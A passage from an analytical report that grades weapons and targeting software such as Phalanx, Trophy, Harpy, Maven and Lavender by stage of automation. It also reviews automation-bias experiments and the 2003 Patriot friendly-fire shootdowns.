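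The radar does the searching, so information acquisition is at grade 2 if the operator can redirect the radar or look at its unfiltered returns during an attack, and at grade 3 otherwise. Information analysis has the same uncertainty. Operators can adjust the speed limits by hand, as Boulanin and Verbruggen note, but this changes the rule for all objects and does not correct the classification of one. Larger air defence systems often send a radio query to check whether an aircraft is friendly. Guns of this type usually lack that check, so they classify an object as a threat based on little more than its speed and heading.

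Air defence systems generally have two firing modes. In one, an operator must approve each launch, so decision selection is grade 1. In the other, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the operator stops it, so decision selection is grade 2. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally use the second mode, since a ship has only seconds left by the time it needs one, but they found too little information on rules of engagement to compare systems. Action implementation is grade 2 in both modes, because the gun aims and fires by itself and the operator can stop the burst, though not the rounds already fired.

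Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks. Sensors detect an incoming rocket or missile, and the system fires a projectile or a blast of pellets to destroy it or knock it off course. The best-known example is Israel's Trophy, which the Israeli army used on Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014.

Active protection systems have much less time to react than Phalanx. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a calculation that a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was fired from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one fired from 10 metres. People need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, even with no decision to make. All 17 models in the SIPRI dataset were designed to detect, identify, track and select projectiles without human help.

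That makes Trophy's profile (3,3,3,3) during an interception. The crew has no veto once the missile is on its way. They can override the system or switch it off, but this doesn't make it grade 2, because switching it off leaves the tank unprotected against every missile and doesn't let the crew look at one approaching object and decide to spare it.

Drozd, an older Soviet system, had a slightly lower profile of (2,3,3,3). It covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew could redirect its sensor by turning the turret, which puts acquisition at 2 on the scale from 0 to 3. Replacing Drozd with a system that covers every direction protects the tank better, but it raises acquisition to 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so the crew can no longer influence any part of the process.

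### The Harpy and its successors

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that destroys radars. Its crew loads a search area and a set of radar frequencies, then launches it from a truck. It flies to the area and circles for up to nine hours while its seeker scans for transmissions. If a signal matches one of the loaded frequencies, the Harpy dives at the source.

The original Harpy has the profile (3,3,3,3). It searches without an operator and identifies objects by matching their signals to stored frequencies. It then selects a radar and dives at it without needing approval, and no one can call it back. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes it as a "fire and forget" weapon. People decide beforehand where it will search, which frequencies it will look for and whether to launch it. But when it takes off, the launch crew may not know which radar it will hit or whether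 it will find one.

Watts and Bode report that the Harpy's manufacturer later developed a data link that let an operator designate targets remotely. A Harpy with that link could have lower grades for decision selection and action implementation. They also warn that public information on loitering munitions is patchy and sometimes contradictory, and that a weapon may have an autonomous feature that its users have never fielded.

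Newer members of the family combine a radar seeker with cameras. The Harop, for example, can hunt radars by itself or send video to an operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the operator in the second mode as supervising the weapon and able to abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, which puts action implementation at 2. They call this mode human-in-the-loop, which would suggest grade 1 for decision selection, but the power to abort doesn't establish that the operator must approve the target first. If the Harop dives unless the operator aborts, decision selection is also at 2.

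The evidence is clearer for the Mini Harpy. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, reports that a person with a video feed approves each strike and can stop it up to the last moment, so the weapon gets a 1 for decision selection and a 2 for action implementation. The company also advertises a "fully autonomous" option. Kayser thinks this most likely means attacking without approval, but the company's material is unclear. Some firms use "autonomous" as a selling point, while others stress human control because of the political debate, so a brochure is weak evidence for either a high or a low grade.

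The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, detects people by their heat and movement. Its maker originally designed it to carry out the whole process, including firing, by itself. Prospective buyers were worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and give the command to shoot. According to the company, every user at the time of SIPRI's survey had chosen that mode. A coder would grade the turret's decision selection 3 based on its capability, but 1 or even 0 based on its actual use.

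### Ukrainian drones in the last stretch

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually depend on a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam those links. The link is often weakest just before impact, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers, so manufacturers have added software that guides the drone over the final stretch.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes two uses of what it calls "last mile" autonomy in drones. In one, the software helps an operator aim or extends the operator's reach, but does not search large areas for targets. In the other, the software takes over if the drone loses contact with its operator. The paper cites the Ukrainian firms TAF Industries and The Fourth Law, among others.

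Once the pilot has marked a target, the profile is the same as for the drone that locked onto a truck. It is (0,0,0,3) if the link fails and (0,0,0,2) if the link holds and the pilot can abort. The pilot may not know in advance which will apply, since that depends on the enemy's jamming. Some software may also outline possible vehicles on the pilot's screen. If the pilot has to accept the label, information analysis rises to 1.

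The profile changes much more if jamming begins before the pilot has marked anything. A drone that can only follow a marked object has nothing to follow, but a drone that can recognise vehicles for itself might go on to find and attack one. Its profile from that point would be (3,3,3,3). Both products could be sold as protection against jamming. *Stop Saying "AI"* says that such systems will often not be properly autonomous weapons but will retain that capability. Public descriptions of a drone often don't state whether its software needs a person to mark the target first, so this is the question to put to the manufacturer.

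### Maven and Lavender

Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets but don't apply force, so they have no grade of their own for action implementation. That grade comes from the weapon used afterwards, and ranges from 0 for an unguided bomb that an aircrew drops to 3 for a missile that nobody can recall.

The Maven Smart System is a US military platform, built by Palantir, that combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria earlier that month. Moore said people checked the software's output at every step.

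On that account, information acquisition is at 2, because the software sifts the images but analysts can open them. Information analysis is at 1 if a label counts only after an analyst has confirmed it, and at 2 if unconfirmed labels stay on the shared map until someone corrects them. Decision selection is at 0 if the software only marks objects that look like targets, such as rocket launchers, and would rise to 1 if it also suggested an order of attack. Bloomberg reported that Central Command had tried software that recommended an order of attack and a choice of weapon, but that the software frequently did worse than people. These grades describe the system in early 2024, and later versions may do more.

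The magazine +972 revealed the Israeli system Lavender in April 2024, in an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers then approved the names for attack. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind a score.

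The Israeli military disputed this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and that its information systems were tools for analysts.

If the officers were right, decision selection was at 1, since a person approved each name. Information analysis was at 2, because that person could look at the data but didn't have to. Acquisition was at 2 for the same reason, although the officers may not have had access to everything the system collected. If the military was right, an analyst used a database to help work out who was a militant, so analysis was at 0 or 1 and decision selection was probably at 0.

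Even on the officers' account, Lavender's first three grades are close to those of a version of Maven that recommends targets, though an analyst might spend an hour checking one of Maven's suggestions. The most troubling part of the account is how little checking the officers did, which the grades don't show. Noting the checking time of "about 20 seconds per person" next to the profile would be more informative than any of the four grades.

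### A naval vessel designed stage by stage

The uneven profiles of these systems may not be intentional. A drone may have a high grade for action because steering towards a marked object was easier to automate than recognising an object. A small Dutch study examined whether naval experts would choose different levels of autonomy for different stages.

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, worked on uncrewed boats that patrol in a fleet. They started from the NASA scale for the OODA loop by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*. NASA's engineers had designed it to answer how autonomous each function should be, because they thought too many designers simply aimed for as much autonomy as possible. The Dutch team gave each level a name and a position relative to the loop:

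| Level | Name | Division of work | Human's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | The person does everything | Is the loop |
| 2 | Operated | The person does every step, with the machine as a tool | In |
| 3 | Informed | The person assigns tasks and the machine carries them out under strict supervision | In |
| 4 | Task delegation | The machine proposes tasks and the person selects one, but the machine goes ahead if the person doesn't choose in time | In |
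| 5 | Play delegation | The machine selects a prepared plan and the person has a limited time to veto it | On |
| 6 | Goal delegation | The machine creates and starts tasks to meet a goal, and the person can intervene only afterwards | On |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | The machine runs the mission, reports only when necessary and allows an override after it has acted | On |
| 8 | Mission delegation | The machine runs the mission with no updates or intervention | Out |

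The team built two interfaces, one using level 4 throughout and the other using level 6 throughout. Two experts in naval operations tried both in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. They had no clear overall preference, and each level had strengths in different situations.

The team then designed a mixed version. It gathers and prioritises information at level 6, but lets the operator open the detailed data. It also interprets the data at level 6, giving reasons for its labels and an unfiltered view for checking them. For decisions, it ranks possible actions at level 4, and the operator can create others. It carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping boats from colliding, automatically at level 6, but uses level 4 for safety-critical or escalatory actions. Two more experts evaluated this version in a similar way. Van Tuijn and colleagues report that the evaluations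 confirmed a preference for different levels at different steps, depending on the context.

This is weak evidence that mixed designs are better. Only four experts took part, and the two pairs saw different designs, so nobody compared all three. The team also built the mixed version in response to the first pair's comments, which gave it an advantage. The paper reports the experts' preferences but no measurements of speed or errors. Its abstract says the evaluation confirmed that mixed patterns best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities, but its conclusion says the claims for the mixed version "have not yet been fully evaluated". The study does show that people who know naval operations can work with a stage-by-stage description and have opinions about individual stages, which is useful to know before asking a ministry to adopt one.

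The study also shows why a coder should read the rules behind a label. The mixed version's level 4 mode is called "human-approved execution", and the scale counts it as in the loop. But in the detailed design, the system acts either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. An escalatory action could therefore go ahead without approval because the operator was busy with another boat. On the scale from 0 to 3, this mode is grade 2 for decision selection, but it would be grade 1 if approval were required and there were no countdown.

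### Comparing the profiles

The table gives the grades for the main systems. Two numbers in one cell mean that public evidence can't settle the grade.

| System and mode | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action | Sources | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 | Boulanin and Verbruggen | Whether the operator can check radar data during an attack |
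| Trophy, on a crewed tank | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Boulanin and Verbruggen | Whether switching the system off counts as a veto |
| Harpy, original version | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Boulanin and Verbruggen; Watts and Bode | Which Harpys in service have a data link |
| Ukrainian drone with a marked target, link lost | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 3 | *Stop Saying "AI"* | Whether software labels vehicles for the pilot |
| Maven, early 2024 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | Set by the weapon | Bloomberg | Whether unconfirmed labels count, and whether the software ranks targets |
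| Lavender, as officers described it | 2 | 2 | 1 | Set by the weapon | +972 | Whether the officers' account is right |

A single grade describes the first three weapons almost as well as four separate grades, because militaries built them to run the whole process quickly or out of contact, and their grades are similar in every stage. The Harpy and Trophy get a 3 whether one takes the highest grade, the average or the decision grade. Phalanx gets a 2 or close to it if one takes the average or the decision grade.

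A single autonomy grade misrepresents both the drone and the software. The drone ranks with a rifle if the grade is the one for the decision stage, and with a Harpy if it is the highest grade from any stage. Lavender's decision grade of 1 doesn't show how far the officers depended on its scores. The count of 50 decision aids in SIPRI's survey has the same problem, because it doesn't show how much of each operator's information about the target came from the machine.

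Even four grades don't separate some weapons that most people would want different rules for. Trophy and the Harpy have identical profiles, but Trophy fires at projectiles about to hit the tank it is mounted on, while the Harpy can spend hours looking for a radar up to 200 kilometres from its launcher.

Two careful coders could disagree about at least one grade in every row. Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether a Phalanx operator can inspect the radar data, and a manual or an honest answer from the manufacturer would settle them. Others would remain even with full access to the weapon. Two coders watching the same Trophy interception could disagree about whether the crew's off switch makes the grade a 2 or a 3, because one is grading the system over an afternoon and the other a single shot. A published profile therefore needs to state the mode, the period it covers and the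 rule behind any contested grade, so that anyone who grades the same weapon differently can see why.

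## Experiments on which stage of automation misleads people

An officer who approves a named target after 20 seconds may be careless, overworked or right to trust the software, and interviews can't easily show which. In an experiment, researchers know the correct answer and can deliberately make the machine give a wrong one. If they also vary which stage the machine automates, they can see at which stage people are worst at catching its mistakes.

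These experiments usually test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst approves an attack on a bread van because software labelled it a rocket launcher. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a real launcher that the software left off the map.

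Following a machine isn't always a bias. If software identifies 95% of vehicles correctly and a tired analyst identifies 80%, the analyst will usually do better by deferring to the software. The opposite mistake, rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement, is called algorithm aversion. It can also kill people, for example if the analyst overrides a correct warning that a building is a school.

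### A list or a recommendation

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advise keeping decision automation moderate, partly because of two experiments they describe in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. In the first, published by Crocoll and Coury in 1990, people had to identify and engage targets in an air defence task with help from an imperfect aid. The aid's mistakes did more harm when it gave recommendations than when it gave status information about a target.

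Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found the same pattern in 2007 with a more realistic simulation, in which participants matched friendly units to enemy ones on a battlefield. One aid only listed the possible pairings, with distances and similar facts. The other three recommended pairings: one ranked them all, one gave the top three and one gave only the best. The recommendations were correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

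When the aids were right, all of them improved accuracy. The recommendations helped more than the plain list, and the single best choice helped most. Correct recommendations also made people faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, including the full ranking, but not with the plain list. All three kinds would get grade 1 for decision selection, so the coarse scale loses little information here.

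The damage was also greater when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. People had less reason to doubt the more accurate aid, so they were less prepared for its mistakes.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offer two explanations for the difference between the aids. People with a plain list still have to work out how good each option is, so they are more likely to notice a bad one. Those given a recommendation may also stop looking for options the machine didn't suggest.

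It doesn't follow that the plain list is the better aid overall. That depends on how often the recommendations are wrong. If an aid is right with probability *r*, a person's overall accuracy is *r* times their accuracy when the aid is right, plus (1 − *r*) times their accuracy when it is wrong. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiment:

| Aid | Person's accuracy when aid is right | Person's accuracy when aid is wrong | Overall, *r* = 60% | Overall, *r* = 80% | Overall, *r* = 95% |
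|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 85% | 80% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| Recommendation | 95% | 40% | 73% | 84% | 92% |

In this example, the aids lead to the same number of mistakes at 80% reliability. Above that, the recommendation leads to fewer mistakes in total, even though it misleads people more often when it is wrong. The advice to keep decision automation moderate unless it is perfectly reliable therefore needs a further argument. One possible argument is that mistakes caused by software are worse than the same number of human mistakes, because every headquarters using the software may make the same mistake on the same day.

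These experiments also tested a mild form of information automation, a list of distances, which doesn't imply any particular action. The label "enemy rocket launcher" is also an output of information analysis, but to an officer under orders to destroy rocket launchers it is nearly a recommendation to attack. Even the early air defence experiment is hard to classify, because Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo count its recommendation as decision automation but say it concerned the target's identification, which an autonomy profile would place in the analysis stage. The results therefore give little support to the idea that people can safely rely on highly automated target labels as long as they make the final decision.

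### Letting the machine act

Other experiments compared a machine that leaves the last step to a person with one that also carries it out. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested both arrangements in a flight simulator with the same 12 pilots, who had an average of 1,183 flying hours. A computer handled the targeting up to the weapon's release, and then either the pilot or the computer released the weapon. At the same time, the pilot followed a flight path and responded to warning lights and gauges.

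The pilots responded to the lights and gauges in an average of 3.28 seconds when they kept control of the release, against 3.81 seconds when the computer fired, which favours keeping the pilot involved. But Hancock also reports that they followed the flight path more accurately when the computer did everything, and it is hard to weigh that accuracy against a half-second difference in response time. The averages printed for manual and automated flying also contradict the written conclusion that automation helped, possibly because someone swapped them.

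The experiment also tested whether pilots noticed the computer's mistakes, by having it choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. When the computer fired as well, the pilots only had to report afterwards how many targets it had correctly destroyed, and all but one of their answers were right. But Hancock had told them to expect that question, and the trial had only one target a minute for six minutes, which is an easier task than most people supervising a weapon will have.

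A submarine tracking experiment, *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), gave less reassuring results. Participants classified nearby vessels, marked each one's closest point of approach and dived when necessary. One group worked without automation, one received recommendations from it, and one had it carry out the actions. Late in the task, the automation began recommending or making wrong classifications.

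People whose machine acted by itself were less likely to notice the failure than people who received recommendations. Immediately afterwards, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had worked without automation. But they did no worse on a test of how well they understood the overall situation. A weapon's crew might similarly give a good account of what is happening around them and still miss the machine's mistake.

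The recommendations made people worse at the tasks that the machine didn't help with, whereas full automation did not. In a real attack, requiring a person to approve every classification may keep them alert to the machine's errors but distract them from something else, such as a radio message about civilians near the target.

### Target recognition on a crowded screen

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, studied what people do with the attention that automation frees. In five-minute missions, participants identified targets from a simulated drone, directed a ground robot, answered radio calls and watched a map. Occasionally an icon on the map moved, and participants had to press a key if they noticed.

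In a preliminary experiment without automation, 16 young adults noticed 35% of these moves during the drone task, but only 13% when the move happened while the robot's status bar was flashing. This is a problem for any weapon with grade 2 in the later stages, because a person can only stop an attack if they notice that something has changed. A supervisor may look directly at a screen showing a vehicle entering the target area and not see the vehicle.

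Another 16 young adults then worked with and without software that identified the drone's targets. In the "static" version, the software switched on halfway through every mission. In the "adaptive" version, it switched on halfway through only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon moves by then. Results for the second half of the mission were better with the software, as were the workload ratings, which people gave for each mission as a whole:

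| Measure | No software | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The software clearly helped people with the rest of the mission, which supports automating parts of information analysis. The difference between the static and adaptive versions is harder to interpret. Almost everyone fell below the threshold, so the adaptive software switched on in 60 of 64 missions and gave people the same help at the same moment as the static version. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the improvement to help that responds to individual need, but the help differed in only four missions, and excluding the people in those missions didn't change the results. The improvement must have some other cause, possibly chance.

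The experiment shows a benefit of automating the analysis stage but provides little evidence about the risk, because it didn't examine how people reacted to wrong identifications.

### Pooling 18 experiments

The 2014 meta-analysis at issue in the debate over levels of automation pooled 18 experiments, mostly outside the military. It found that more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

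The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation, the measure that combines level and stage. They then ranked the results, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the result always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
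|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These numbers measure how consistent each pattern was, not how large, so a correlation of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by 34%. Workload followed a weak pattern. It fell with automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

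The most important result for autonomy profiles came from six experiments in which the automation moved from supporting analysis to supporting the choice of an action. The correlation with performance was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once the machine takes over some of the choosing. They suggested that making choices themselves helps people keep track of the situation.

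The figure of −0.90 supports separating the second and third grades, but its basis is narrow. Judging by the values published for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary may still be real, particularly since the 2007 battlefield experiment found a similar difference by another method. But two experiments from one team are not enough to establish how much the risk rises between the two grades.

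The table's figures for breakdowns measure how well people do a task by hand after the automation stops, not automation bias, which is the tendency to follow wrong advice from a machine. Analysts know that something is wrong when the screen goes blank, but they may not when it shows a false label with high confidence. The meta-analysis counted cases of people following wrong advice under awareness of the situation, mixed with other measures.

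None of the 18 experiments compared high automation in an early stage with low automation in a later one, and the researchers said they had no way to rank such a pair. The experiments can help predict what happens when a new version of a weapon has a higher grade for a stage, but they can't show whether the drone that locked onto a truck or the targeting software is more likely to mislead its operator.

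### Nuclear plant crews

Jamieson and Skraaning had already objected that most of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed test procedures by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computer system. Their awareness of the situation rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. Their handling of failures didn't get worse, and the predicted changes in workload didn't appear.

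Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. The failure was a valve that didn't close. The computer system kept working and never gave the crews wrong instructions, so it isn't surprising that more help from it did no harm. They also objected that the measure of awareness covered which readings were important but not what those readings were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

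They had three further objections. The experiment had only eight crews in each arrangement, perhaps too few to detect a difference. It also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures. Finally, the operators reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased, which Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight because the operators' performance hadn't changed.

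The first objection is decisive on automation bias, because crews can't follow bad advice that nobody gives them. But the reply doesn't show that the lumberjack effect applies to professionals either. In Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier review of experiments without students, only one experiment measured performance after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no relationship between their performance and the amount of automation. Another experiment, by Sarter and Schroeder, put airline pilots in a full simulator and found a trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance when the automation failed. There are too few experiments with professionals to settle whether the effect applies to them.

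The valve experiment is relevant to some weapon failures, though. Targeting software can work as designed and still produce a false picture because a sensor is damaged or an enemy has put out decoys. An aid that helps a crew find the faulty sensor might make them safer, even at a high level of automation. An aid's effect depends heavily on whether the aid itself is giving false information, and a grade doesn't record that.

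### AI advice about whom to kill

In more recent experiments, people make simulated decisions about force with advice from AI. Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people decide whether to carry out drone strikes. According to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*, participants briefly saw eight photographs of targets marked as friend or foe, then had to decide quickly about individual targets. After they gave a first answer, an AI gave a second opinion, and they could change their answer. The researchers had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that its advice was random.

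About two-thirds of the participants let the AI influence their decisions. *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, from the researchers' university, UC Merced, reports that first answers were right about 70% of the time and final answers about 50%, roughly what people would score by copying the random advice every time. These figures are approximate. If the AI disagreed half the time and people switched in two-thirds of those cases, accuracy would fall to about 57% rather than 50%.

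In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, many people changed an answer they had already committed to after the robot gave its own. In the officers' account of Lavender, the machine's answer came first, which may make it even harder to form an independent view. A physical robot in the study was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and making a virtual robot more humanlike increased trust only modestly.

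It is less clear that these people failed to check the advice, because they could compare it only with their memory of some briefly shown photographs. Someone who is 70% confident in their memory should switch if they think the AI is right more than 70% of the time. Their mistake was to overestimate the AI's accuracy, which they had no information about in the task. An officer who can open the intelligence behind a score but doesn't is making a different mistake. Better access to evidence would help only if the officer had the time and inclination to use it.

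The experiment also didn't compare stages. A second opinion on whether someone is an enemy belongs to information analysis, and advice to shoot belongs to decision selection, but in this experiment, classifying someone as an enemy almost determined whether to shoot. The experiment therefore can't show that decision selection misleads people more than information analysis. It does suggest that a wrong label is enough to change a decision to kill, even when a person makes it.

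In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested who is most likely to defer to AI by giving about 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly towards algorithm aversion. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. An army would need to test for that before relying on training as a safeguard.

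Findings about the general public may not apply to officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public. Cadets are closer to the people who will use targeting software, although most have yet to make a decision in combat. Comparing groups can show who is more susceptible, but researchers would still have to vary which stage the aid automates to find out which one misleads people.

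Work with civilian pilots suggests that the timing of advice also matters. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) compared a system that recommends where to divert in an emergency with one that helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight. The concern was that a recommendation makes pilots reason backwards from the machine's answer, whereas continuous information lets them form their own view first. A later recommendation might then do less harm, because pilots can compare it with that view. In an autonomy profile, decision selection is at grade 1 whether the recommendation arrives before or after the person has studied the situation, so the order is worth noting beside the profile, along with the checking time.

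### Students, displays and stakes

Most of this evidence comes from students or members of the public who learned a task shortly before the experiment. It can show that a wrong recommendation can mislead people who have better information in front of them, but not how often it will mislead an experienced intelligence officer. The officer may spot an error because they know that a rocket launcher is unlikely to be parked in a particular street. But they may also have seen the software be right many times, which could make them more likely to trust it when it is wrong. The student figures are therefore not necessarily too high for experienced officers.

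The frequency of errors is another difference. In the battlefield experiment, the aid was wrong in at least one recommendation out of five, so people had many chances to learn to distrust it. People often miss a machine's first failure and get better at catching later ones, so an experiment that averages over many failures could underestimate the danger from a system that almost never fails. On the other hand, experimenters usually place failures at random, while real failures tend to have causes such as fog, unusual vehicles or decoys. An experienced operator might learn when to be suspicious, which a volunteer facing random errors can't do.

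With a simple display, researchers know exactly what a person saw and what the right answer was, but a task with one correct pairing leaves out much of what makes targeting difficult. An officer may have to weigh conflicting reports, ask a colleague or delay the attack. Some of these steps give the officer a chance, absent from the laboratory task, to catch an error. Others, such as asking a colleague who relies on the same software, may only appear to.

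No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a real strike. Holbrook and colleagues showed people pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real. Follow-up interviews suggested they took it seriously. But they weren't afraid for their own lives, they had no commander demanding more targets, and nobody would investigate them for a mistake. Real stakes might make an officer check more carefully for fear of killing a child, or approve faster for fear of an incoming attack.

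Comparisons between two versions of an aid probably transfer to combat better than any single error rate, since many of the differences between experiments and combat affect both versions. The best-supported finding, backed by two military simulations, is that wrong recommendations mislead people more than neutral information does. Designers of targeting software would also need to know whether wrong labels are safer than wrong recommendations, which is less certain. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of trained officers the same footage, using software that makes the same rare mistakes but labels objects for one group and recommends attacks to the other. They could then count how many wrong strikes each group approved.

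## Accidents and the stage at which they began

Unlike experimenters, investigators of a real shootdown can't choose when the machine goes wrong, but they study trained crews who believed that something was about to hit them. The accidents below all come from air defence, where recordings and inquiries sometimes let investigators compare what the sensors measured with what the crew believed.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

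Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Like other air defence systems, it has a semi-automatic mode, which is grade 1 for decision selection, and an automatic mode, which is grade 2. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and radar tracks are easier to misread.

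During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a battery watching for ballistic missiles began tracking the Tornado near the start of its descent. It queried the aircraft through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have displayed the fault.

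The accident therefore began in information acquisition, when Patriot received no IFF reply from the Tornado. It became dangerous in analysis, when Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software used the Tornado's flight path and other characteristics, including the missing reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

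The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence without asking anyone, and they launched. The board estimated they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. A minute is probably the better estimate, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the figure in passing. The two may, however, have timed different things.

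The crew had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous operation", meaning that the battery was isolated, not that software controlled it. The board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

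*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British board, however, listed the faulty IFF as one of eight factors, which also included the software's criteria, the crew's training and the rules of engagement.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor's seeker searched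 for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

Other accounts differ. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports a military finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The accident began in acquisition if the radar tracked something that wasn't there, or in analysis if the software mislabelled a real jet. The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

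The standby arrangement looked like grade 1 for decision selection, since no missile could launch without a human order. But the order applied to the launchers and not to a target, so it released missiles against whatever the software had already selected. If the track was false, the interceptor's seeker, not a person, selected the F/A-18, so the choice of the object actually struck was at grade 3.

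An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, because it thought there was enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley attributed the board's view to hindsight bias and thought the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the Army Research Laboratory found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, worked on the question with a team that read the inquiry reports, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

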